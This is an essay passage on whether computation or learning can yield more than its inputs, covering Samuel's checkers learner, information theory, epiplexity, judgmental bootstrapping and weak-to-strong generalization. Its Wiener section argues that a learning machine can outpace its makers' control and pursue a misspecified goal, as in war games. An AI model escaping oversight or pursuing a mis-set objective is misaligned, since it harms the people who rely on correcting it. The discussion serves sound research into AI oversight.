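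score = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ

Each term *t* measures one feature of the position, such as how freely each side can move, and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts and whether it is good or bad. The program rated each move by the worst position the opponent's reply could lead to. If one move could lead to positions scoring 8 or −3, depending on the reply, and another to positions scoring 2 or 1, the program would choose the second, because its worst outcome is 1 instead of −3.

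Samuel tried two ways of learning. In one, rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with their scores. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score already reflected a search of three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but it played the middle game poorly. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice" and thought it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve much.

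The other method changed the formula itself. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same formula throughout each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula, though in later tests Alpha first had to win a majority of games. If Alpha lost about three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track. This is selection by results, much as in Ashby's chess player, though the new material came from a list of features Samuel had drawn up rather than from random numbers.

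Alpha could learn during a game by comparing, at each turn, the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the formula had probably scored the position too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight. Samuel relied on the fact that a crude formula becomes more reliable when a player looks further ahead with it. The look-ahead could therefore be used to correct the formula, and the better formula then improved the next look-ahead.

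Testing the formula only against its own look-ahead was risky, because a useless formula could pass. One that simply counted the squares on the board, for example, would always match its look-ahead. Samuel prevented this by fixing one term, the advantage in pieces, by hand. He pointed out that if the sign of this term had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

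In a first series of 28 games, Alpha's play was "extremely poor" over the first seven. Fairly good amateurs who played it during the third set of seven found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching "a better-than-average player". Its progress was erratic, and it lost five of its last seven games against Beta. After some repairs, it won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series of 28. It learned to play a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner.

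Samuel's checkers program had come to play better than he did, which is much easier than beating the best players. Samuel warned that he had not run enough games to show that the learning was stable or that it would find the best weights.

Samuel's program also does not quite meet Ashby's condition, since nothing stopped it from looking further ahead than Samuel could. He later attributed its victories over him to memory, accuracy and speed, but those can't be the whole explanation. The computer was as fast in the first game as in the twenty-eighth, yet its play improved from very poor to better than average, so the improvement must have come from the formula. Nobody tested whether the final formula would have beaten Samuel if the program had looked no further ahead than he could.

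### Whether Samuel contradicted himself

A year after this report, Samuel told Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. His own paper shows fairly exactly what he put into this one. He gave it the rules of checkers, the look-ahead procedure, the fixed value of pieces, the method of learning and a list of 38 other features, of which the formula used 16 at a time. He did not give it standard openings or other expert advice, and wrote that he had "consistently resisted" the temptation. Nor did he specify which features mattered, how much they mattered, or, in many cases, whether they were good or bad. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program had corrected many terms that had started with the wrong sign.

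Samuel did not put in the weights, and some of what he did put in was wrong and was later dropped. But he wrote the rule by which the program changed its weights. When Alpha played Beta, no outside opponent contributed anything, and the game rules he had programmed determined who was ahead. Everything the program learned in those games followed from what he had supplied. His two statements are therefore consistent if "put in" means supplying a procedure and not the answers.

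The list of features limited the program in one way. Samuel could not define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, so he could not program them, and he had no satisfactory way for the machine to invent its own features. This gives some support to the view that a machine is confined to its makers' concepts. But there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from the list of 38, even before any choice of weights, and no designer could have compared them by thought alone.

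### Wiener's warning

Wiener drew a more alarming lesson from the same program. He wrote that it needed 10 to 20 hours to surpass its programmer. He accepted that the factors it could consider were fixed, but wrote that people who had played it found originality in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy. He concluded that the man who made it no longer had fully effective control over it.

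He thought people could probably work out sooner or later how any machine behaves, but that this might be too late, because the machine acts faster than anyone can analyse it. A driver who understands perfectly well how a car works may still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly to brake in time. In a harmless example from Samuel's experiments, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta took over Alpha's formula during part of the second series, so Samuel could not strictly compare that series' scores with those of the first.

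Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. A machine's makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real experience would probably mean that humanity had already been wiped out. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might gain "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. The machine's superiority to its makers makes it dangerous here, since a weaker player could not have carried a bad objective so far.

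Samuel still disagreed in 1981, when he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That was a reasonable comment on the computers of 1981, few of which learned anything. But it does not address the point about speed, which would matter more as machines made more decisions and learned more of their behaviour.

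### Predicting more than the writers knew

Samuel's program could correct its maker's mistakes because it played games and learned from the results. In the first stage of its training, a language model only predicts text that people wrote, and many people conclude that nothing in this training would push it to develop abilities the writers lacked.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that this conclusion confuses writing a text with predicting it. (GPTs are the kind of language model behind ChatGPT.) He supposed that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,051, 83, 97" could pick the primes first and multiply them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8,051 first, and can predict what comes next only by factoring it.

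The measure used in training, the average of −log *p*, reflects this difference. There are 21 two-digit primes. A model that gives each of them the same probability of coming next scores ln 21, or about 3.04. A model that can factor the product and has learned that the smaller prime always comes first scores close to 0. Training lowers this score, so it favours the ability to factor, even if every writer on the internet could only multiply. Yudkowsky did not expect models of the time to manage this with large primes. He used the example to show that being able to write something is not always enough to predict it.

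Scientific papers and news stories can also record things their writers could not have predicted. Scientists may have run an experiment because they did not know what the result would be. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the example of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their book about the dangers of AI. In the late 1500s, Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night but never found the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later found them using Brahe's data. Suppose someone trained an AI on texts written up to 1601 and then had it predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Its predictions would improve if it could work out when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped with that, even though Brahe did not know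 the laws himself.

This answers the argument from data, but it applies to some data more than others. Where most writers share a mistake, training still favours a model that repeats it. Brahe's journal is different because he mostly recorded observations of Mars rather than his opinions about it. Text that records events lets a model learn from more than people's beliefs. Most large collections of text contain both records and opinions, often on the same page.

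The accuracy needed to fit the data also matters. Astronomers before Kepler had long forecast the backward motion of Mars, though with noticeable errors, using a system of circles moving on circles. A model might learn something similar. Training leads to the true law only if that law predicts the remaining data better and the training procedure can find it.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pressed this objection. One wrote that we can infer very little about what a system of limited size will learn from what its training measure would ideally reward. Another saw no reason to think that existing designs, with any realistic amount of data, could become such good predictors. The post also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. A critic replied that the comparison makes no sense, because human brains also predict their sensory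 input and can always do it better. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the claim that learning to imitate people can't make a system more capable than they are. He agreed that it would be false to say that doing the models' task perfectly is harder than doing the human one perfectly.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim only that training on human text is enough to surpass people "in principle". They consider separately whether present designs, training methods and data are enough in practice. When they drafted their answer in early 2025, they thought language models fell slightly short. They mentioned studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics, a result uncomfortably close to the Brahe example. A later note adds that AI systems have since begun to do new mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways. But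 developers now also train such systems by reinforcement learning, so their successes don't show how far prediction alone could have taken them. The same is true of AlphaGo, the Go program that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence, which studied human games but also improved by playing against itself.

A model that does learn more than its sources may still not show it in its output. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a man so well that she can guess which mistakes he will make. When she plays him, she makes those mistakes, although she is less prone to error herself. A model that continues a text by a confused writer should produce confused text, even if it could have given the right answer. Testing the argument therefore means scoring a model's answers against the facts, on questions that the people it learned from got wrong.

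## Whether computation can yield anything that was not in the input

The arguments about makers and data rest on a more general one, that a computer only transforms its input and so can't produce anything that wasn't already in it. The data processing inequality seems to confirm this. It is a theorem of information theory, the mathematics of messages and signals that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

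### The data processing inequality

Let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* the data that someone has collected about it, and *Z* whatever a computer works out from *Y* alone. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. According to the inequality,

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

so *Z* carries no more information about the world than *Y* does. This is true of any program, however clever. It is also true of programs that use random numbers, as long as the numbers are unrelated to *X*, so Bigelow was right that a table of random numbers contains nothing about chess.

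One can prove this by counting, in two ways, the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X*. The total is *I*(*X*; *Y*) plus whatever *Z* adds once *Y* is known, which is nothing, because *Z* came from *Y*. The total is also *I*(*X*; *Z*) plus whatever *Y* adds once *Z* is known, which can't be negative. So *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally common answers, and a label gives the wrong one 30% of the time. A person has one bit of uncertainty before seeing the label and −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits afterwards, so the label carries about 0.12 bits. A program that receives only this label can copy it, reverse it, ignore it or mix it with coin tosses, but its output cannot carry more than 0.12 bits about the truth or be right more than 70% of the time.

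A program can make its output more accurate than its input without adding information. A yes-or-no label that is wrong 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about the right answer. Reversing it raises the accuracy from 10% to 90% and leaves the information unchanged. But somebody has to know that the label is usually wrong to have a reason to reverse it.

The inequality also compares the output with the input as a whole, so an answer worked out from a thousand labels can be more accurate than any of them without violating it. It doesn't measure how much computation is needed to produce the output, which matters most for a machine whose makers supplied a procedure but not the answers.

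### Answers that the input fixes but nobody has

Mutual information measures what an observer could learn from data if they could do any calculation instantly. Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit primes and publishes the product. The product determines the primes, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has read it has no uncertainty left about its factors. Yet finding them by trial and error could mean trying about 10³⁰⁰ numbers. If a machine printed the factors, it would add zero bits, but its owner would still learn something that nobody else could work out.

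The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) points out that a person can know the rules without knowing whether White can force a win. The essay also discusses a 1956 letter to John von Neumann in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. The axioms and the rules of logic determine the answer, and a computer could find it by checking every possible string of symbols. For *n* = 1,000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer can check them all.

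Gödel saw that with a much faster method, one whose time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², machines could take over the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Computer scientists still don't know whether any method exists whose time grows as some fixed power of *n*. This question is the P versus NP problem. Finding such a method would not add any information to the axioms.

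Philosophers reached the same difficulty through logic. In 1945 Carl Hempel maintained that the Pythagorean theorem contains nothing objectively new beyond the postulates it follows from, though it may be "psychologically new" to people who had not noticed it was implicit in them. Jaakko Hintikka asked in 1973 what point logic and mathematics would have if deduction gave no new information, and called the lack of an answer a "scandal of deduction". D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the problem to a common way of measuring information, in which a statement with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. A logical truth has probability 1, so it carries no bits. If *Q* follows from *P*, then "if *P*, then *Q*" is a logical truth, so drawing the conclusion adds no information by this measure.

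Hempel attributes the novelty to human inattention. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that in a suitable notation people could see that a conclusion follows just by looking. One such notation is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. An argument about three basic statements needs eight rows, which anyone can check. An argument about 300 needs 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for many arguments, but nobody knows one that works quickly for all of them. Even a machine that never overlooked anything would have this problem, so the novelty can't be purely psychological.

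Hintikka's own solution was to separate depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it sometimes does. He still classed reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, because a mechanical procedure can check it. D'Agostino and Floridi reply that this procedure is probably not feasible in general. They find the new element in what they call virtual information, which a person assumes temporarily during an argument although the premises don't contain it. For example, the premises might be that a parcel is in London or Leeds, that it will be late if it is in London, and that it will be late if it is in Leeds. To conclude that it will be late, a person can suppose first that it is in London and then that it is in Leeds, though the premises establish neither. Longer arguments may need suppositions inside suppositions, and the number of cases can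 double with each level. On this account, deductions that need no suppositions are uninformative, and a computer can check them quickly. Deductions that do need them are more informative the more deeply the suppositions are nested.

Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is having a method that produces answers in a reasonable time. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, someone who can easily confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 may be unable to name the prime factors of 1,591, although both tasks concern the same fact. In this practical sense, computing can give people knowledge that their premises alone did not.

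### Measuring information for a limited observer

If the trouble comes from assuming unlimited computing power, one remedy is to define information without that assumption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did so by restricting the observer to some set *V* of prediction methods:

*I*ᵥ(*Y* → *X*) = *H*ᵥ(*X*) − *H*ᵥ(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*X*) is the lowest average of −log *p* that any method in *V* can reach when predicting *X* without the data *Y*, and *H*ᵥ(*X* | *Y*) is the lowest average with *Y*. In the paper's example, an encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text for someone with unlimited computing power, but almost none for a program that can only process ordinary language. Decrypting the message gives that program a substantial amount of usable information.

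Xu and colleagues wrote that computing can create usable information, "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. This doesn't violate the inequality, which is about a different quantity from usable information.

Usable information is about how well an observer can predict something. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, wanted to measure how much structure an observer can learn from data. They imagine describing the data in two parts: a program that captures the patterns, and the extra bits needed to reconstruct the data with its help. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the one with the smallest total

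|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where *X* now stands for the data, |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data, and E means the average. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"). The average number of extra bits is their *time-bounded entropy*. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. The sequence 010101… has very little of either.

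Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much structure each one learned. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of the network's error during training and its final level. They also used a more rigorous method, which takes about two to ten times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, though the two methods tended to rank data sets similarly.

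One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. Neural networks were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned the pattern almost at once. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the results from random ones. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three programs were almost equally short and used the same amount of computing, but one produced trivial results, one produced apparently random results, and one produced results with much to learn in them.

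A further test with rule 54 shows how far this depends on the observer. One network had to predict the final row in one step. As it was given more computing power, it at first learned more structure, and Finzi and colleagues think it was recognising recurring shapes and what happened when they collided. Another network could work through the rows in between. It did worse until its computing power passed a threshold, when the program needed to make its predictions suddenly became much shorter, probably because the network had learned the rule itself. An observer with enough computing power to apply the rule 48 times doesn't need to know anything about the shapes.

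Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea behind Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, which is that predicting data can require a skill that producing the data did not. A simple program generated sequences of 512 symbols, using a table of the chances that each of eight symbols would follow another. The program looked up every chance in the full table. The network was given only part of the table before each sequence, so it had to estimate the missing chances from the symbols so far. Its final score matched the best theoretically possible with this estimation strategy, which was not part of the program.

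In a harder version, the network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. It could still learn this when only a few were hidden, but the computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it had to try every possibility. So a network can acquire the skill, but for large primes this kind of learning may take far too much computing to be practical.

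These measurements are evidence that limited learners can extract more from data than the short program that generated the data would suggest. Finzi and colleagues also prove that data sets exist whose epiplexity keeps growing with their size, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, much slower than they see in some natural data. They think there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated the data, but they have not proved it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the structure a learner can find in a simulator's output can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

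The extra structure a network learns is not always useful. Networks learned more structure from chess records that gave the final position before the moves than from records that gave the moves first, although the order makes no difference to the amount of information by Shannon's measure. After further training on new tasks, the networks that had seen the position first were better at judging who was ahead, but both groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

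### Assumptions as a further input

Real learners are short of examples as well as computing power, so they have to guess about cases they have not seen. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that the data alone can't determine how they should guess. For example, if a yes-or-no rule applies to eight possible inputs and a learner has seen the right answer for seven of them, exactly two rules fit those answers, one giving "yes" for the eighth input and the other "no". If every rule is equally likely, no method of guessing is right more than half the time. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases.

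A learner that does better in practice must therefore favour the kinds of rules that tend to hold in the world. Many learning methods, for example, favour rules that give similar answers to similar inputs. This preference may come from the design of the network, the training procedure or the way somebody prepared the data. It is still an input, even though it is not in the data set.

*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) gives an example in which discarding data helps. Two equally common classes of points form round clouds in 1,000 dimensions, with centres four standard deviations apart. A program averages ten labelled examples from each class and assigns each new point to the class with the nearer average. The paper's formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Compressing each point to 100 numbers in a way that preserves the distance between the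 centres cuts this to about 10%, even though the compressed points can't carry more information about the class than the originals. A perfect classifier, which would use the exact centres, would be wrong about 2% of the time with or without the compression. The compression helps the program, which has to estimate the centres from examples, because it removes noise. But the compression has to be learned, and Turgeman and Tirer learn it from unlabelled points, which are another input.

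Particle physicists have argued over a case that seems closer to producing information that was not in the input. They need vast numbers of simulated collisions, and conventional simulations are slow, so many would like to train a generative model on a small simulated sample and have it produce the rest quickly. Intuitively, a model trained on 100 events can't provide more than 100 events' worth of information.

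Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, tested this with a known curve that has two equal humps. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, on 100 random points from the curve. To judge the results, they cut the curve into slices that should each contain the same share of points, and measured how far the actual shares were from equal. By this measure, 10,000 generated points described the curve about as well as 150 to 500 real ones, and the number was higher when the slices were finer. Each generated point was much less informative than a real one, but together they described the curve better than the 100 training points did.

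For comparison, Butter and colleagues fitted a formula to the same 100 points. They specified that the curve consisted of two bell shapes, so the fitting program had to find only five numbers. The result described the curve about as well as 300 to 1,000 real points would. The network was not given this formula, but its design favours smooth curves, and the true curve was smooth. Correct assumptions improved both results, and the more specific assumption helped more.

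*Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity such as a particle's mass. The generated events, the trained network and the original sample together contain no more Fisher information than the original sample alone.

An example in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) helps show how both results can be right. Suppose someone has ten points from a parabola and wants to find its minimum. The lowest point is a poor estimate, and a parabola fitted to all ten gives a much better one. Training a generative model on the ten points and fitting the parabola to its output should bring no further improvement. Similarly, generated events don't help a physicist who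 already makes the best use of the original data, but they do help one who would otherwise only count points in slices, because the network has a bias toward smooth curves.

In a more realistic test using simulated particle showers in a detector, *Calomplification* (2022) found gains in fine detail but not in broad properties such as an average. Smoothing can fill gaps between neighbouring points, but if the values in the sample happen to be too low overall, those in the generated events will be too.

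The assumption can also be wrong. Diefenbacher and colleagues accept generated events for simulations that physicists understand well, but they warn against multiplying real measurements in the same way, because these probably contain features nobody knows about. If a new particle appeared as a narrow spike in the data, a network trained on too few events to reveal the spike would leave it out, no matter how many events it generated.

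### What cannot come out

The claim that nothing new comes out of a machine is true in one sense. If two different states of the world would give a system the same input, its output can't help anyone tell them apart. If two provinces in Mao's China had reported the same harvest when only one had full barns and the other's were empty, no computer could have told from those figures alone which one was starving.

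This limit depends on everything the system receives, including its program, its built-in assumptions, the examples people gave it and any results it gets back from the world. A machine can still find the factors of a number when its makers can't, or estimate a curve more accurately than the raw points do. To show that a model can't answer a question correctly except by luck, one must show that none of its sources contained the answer, and also that working it out from everything the model received is impossible or would take more computing power than is available.

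## How a model of one expert can be more accurate than the expert

A computer can learn to diagnose patients by copying one doctor's judgements, without being told which of them were right. In many studies, even a very simple model trained this way on one person's judgements has been slightly more accurate than that person.

A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert because people are inconsistent. A doctor who reads the same file on Monday and again on Friday may reach two different opinions. A formula that always gives the evidence the weights the doctor usually gives it removes this variation. It also leaves out any sound part of the doctor's judgement that is too subtle for the formula to express. The formula is therefore more accurate than the doctor only if it gains more accuracy from being consistent than it loses by leaving out that judgement.

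### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this with the records of 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the records from seven US hospitals and clinics. Each record contained a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

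Meehl chose the task of telling psychotic profiles from neurotic ones, which ought to have been hard for a simple formula. Clinicians believed that the difference lay in the overall pattern of the scores, so adding up the scores should have worked less well than looking at the whole profile.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

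where the *x*s are a patient's 11 scores and the *b*s are weights. The fitting procedure chose the weights that brought the formula's results as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. It never used the true diagnoses. Goldberg brought those in only afterwards, to see whether the psychologist's ratings or the formula's results matched them better. The measure was correlation, which is 0 when two sets of numbers have no straight-line relation and 1 when they match perfectly.

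| Correlation with the true diagnosis | Psychologists | Formulas fitted to their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical (mean of the 29) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 25 of the 29 cases. In the other four, the psychologist was more accurate, by about 0.01 at most. The most accurate formula copied the psychologist who ranked third, whose own ratings correlated only 0.36 with the diagnoses.

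The gains were small, and neither the psychologists nor the models of them were good at the task. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the diagnoses, and one of 0.31 for about 10%.

Goldberg also checked whether the copies would work on new patients. When he fitted each formula to half of the patients and tested it on the other half, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of the comparisons. The figure was 79% when he fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients (123 people), and 72% with a tenth (86 people). In a separate analysis of the 200 patients from one setting, formulas fitted to just 33 profiles were still more accurate in 62% of the comparisons on the remaining patients. So a psychologist could rate a few dozen patients, use the formula for the others, and probably get slightly better results than by rating them all.

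This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the formula draws on the patient's test scores and on the psychologist's ratings of many other patients.

### What the copy keeps and what it loses

Goldberg explained the results with the lens model equation. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that a person's judgement and the true answer both depend on the same set of clues, but may depend on them in different ways. In the version Goldberg used, a judge's accuracy is

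*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every letter is a correlation:

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the true diagnoses.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best possible linear formula, fitted to the true diagnoses, predicts them. (A linear formula is a weighted sum like the one above.)
- *R*ₛ is how closely the judge's own formula reproduces the judge's ratings.
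- *G* is how far the results of these two formulas agree, which depends on whether the judge gives each clue roughly the right weight.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge has noticed something valid that a linear formula misses, such as a pair of scores that matters only when both are high.

A linear formula reproduces itself perfectly. If it replaces the judge, *R*ₛ becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the accuracy is simply *G* · *R*ₑ. Comparing this with the judge's accuracy gives the condition for the copy to win:

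*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) > *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The left side is the accuracy the copy gains by being consistent, and the right side is the accuracy it loses by ignoring the judge's valid insights that don't fit a linear formula. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reported from unrounded figures.

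So the psychologists saw something real that their formulas missed, which fits the clinicians' belief about patterns, but it improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it. If *C* had been zero, any psychologist whose weights were at all useful would have been less accurate than the copy, except one who already followed a linear formula perfectly.

The same equation explains why copying the average of all 29 psychologists didn't help. The psychologists are unlikely to all lapse on the same profile, so most lapses cancel in the average. This raised *R*ₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, which left less inconsistency for a formula to remove. *C* also rose, from 0.08 to 0.13, probably because averaging reduced the noise but kept the valid insights that several psychologists shared. Copying the average therefore gained only 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11, or 0.036, and lost 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45, or 0.052.

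Averaging all 29 psychologists' judgements improved accuracy more than copying one psychologist typically did (0.35 against 0.31). But it took nearly 25,000 ratings, because every psychologist had to rate all 861 patients. Using a formula to copy one psychologist would save most of that work, but there was no reliable way to choose whom to copy without knowing the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Copies of psychologists who usually agreed with the group did about as well as the group, while copies of those who often disagreed with it did either much better or much worse.

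Where the true diagnoses are known, researchers can derive a formula directly from them. One such formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses. The best possible linear formula for these patients reached 0.46. A copy of a typical psychologist reached only 0.31 because it applied the psychologist's weights consistently but did not correct them. If the psychologist gives too much weight to a score that means little, the copy does the same in every case. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions, a formula that copies them will reproduce those misconceptions.

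Goldberg therefore recommended copying the expert only when outcomes are unavailable. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who must judge from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and only occasionally learns what happened.

### Later tests of judgmental bootstrapping

Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping. Goldberg describes an early demonstration from 1961 by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson. They trained people to give the correct score to each of 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. They made the scores depend on how the features combined, so no linear formula could be completely right. By the end of training, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct scores. A linear formula fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89.

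In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the equation with evidence from many studies to find out when the method should work. He concluded that it improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If so, people can use it even when they have no outcomes to check the results against.

Later reviews mostly support the average gain but suggest it is less dependable. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering about 320,000 judgements. People's judgements had a mean correlation of 0.55 with the right answer, compared with an estimated 0.64 for the formulas modelling their judgements. This advantage tended to be larger when the outcome was more predictable, the judges were less consistent or less experienced, and the experimenters supplied the clues instead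 of leaving people to work them out.

This comparison favours the formulas in two ways. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from *G* and *R*ₑ on the original cases and did not test them on new ones. When an experiment did not report *C*, they also assumed it was zero, which means assuming that the formulas missed none of the person's valid insight. They thought this reasonable for laboratory tasks in which the experimenters had used a known rule to set the right answers, but working professionals may be using information that the researchers never recorded.

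*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) concentrated on tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which people could learn from feedback. Across 52 tasks, the formulas' correlation with the right answer was on average 0.07 higher than people's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so these results do not establish whether copying experts helps. In a second analysis, which corrected for measurement error, the average gain was 0.23, and it was larger over experts than over novices.

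According to the review's text, the formulas did better in 42 tasks, but its task-by-task figures show 35 wins for the formulas, 11 for the people and six ties. The formulas did better than nuclear medicine physicians at estimating the risk of heart disease, and better than managers and sales staff at predicting how much advertising *Time* magazine would sell. They did clearly worse than clinicians at estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests, and slightly worse than agency managers at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed. There was no difference in four weather-forecasting tasks. The two largest gains, both around 0.7, came from a single study of eight students.

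*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on guesses about the weather. The researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city and replaced the estimates with the curve's values. If someone guessed 70, 88 and 76 °F for May, June and July, the curve would probably lower the guess for June.

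The participants' guesses were wrong by 16.1 °F on average, and the curves reduced this by 0.75 °F. Averaging each month's estimate with those for neighboring months had a similar effect. The improvement was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, with no clear improvement for US cities, which people knew more about. A second group could look at a temperature curve for a US city of their choice before guessing. Their average error was 12.7 °F, and fitting curves to their guesses reduced it by 0.63 °F. Looking at real temperatures thus helped more than four times as much as smoothing the guesses, which can't make up for not knowing that January is summer in Sydney.

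### A strong model taught by a weaker one

In all these studies, the model was much simpler than the person it copied. AI developers are more interested in the opposite case, where the learner is more capable than its teacher. They often rely on people to judge a model's output, which will get harder as models start to produce work too complex for people to check, such as a million lines of code.

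Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by replacing the human teacher with a small model. Their experiment, first released in 2023, worked as follows:

1. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task. This was the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels.
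4. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Its score served as the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

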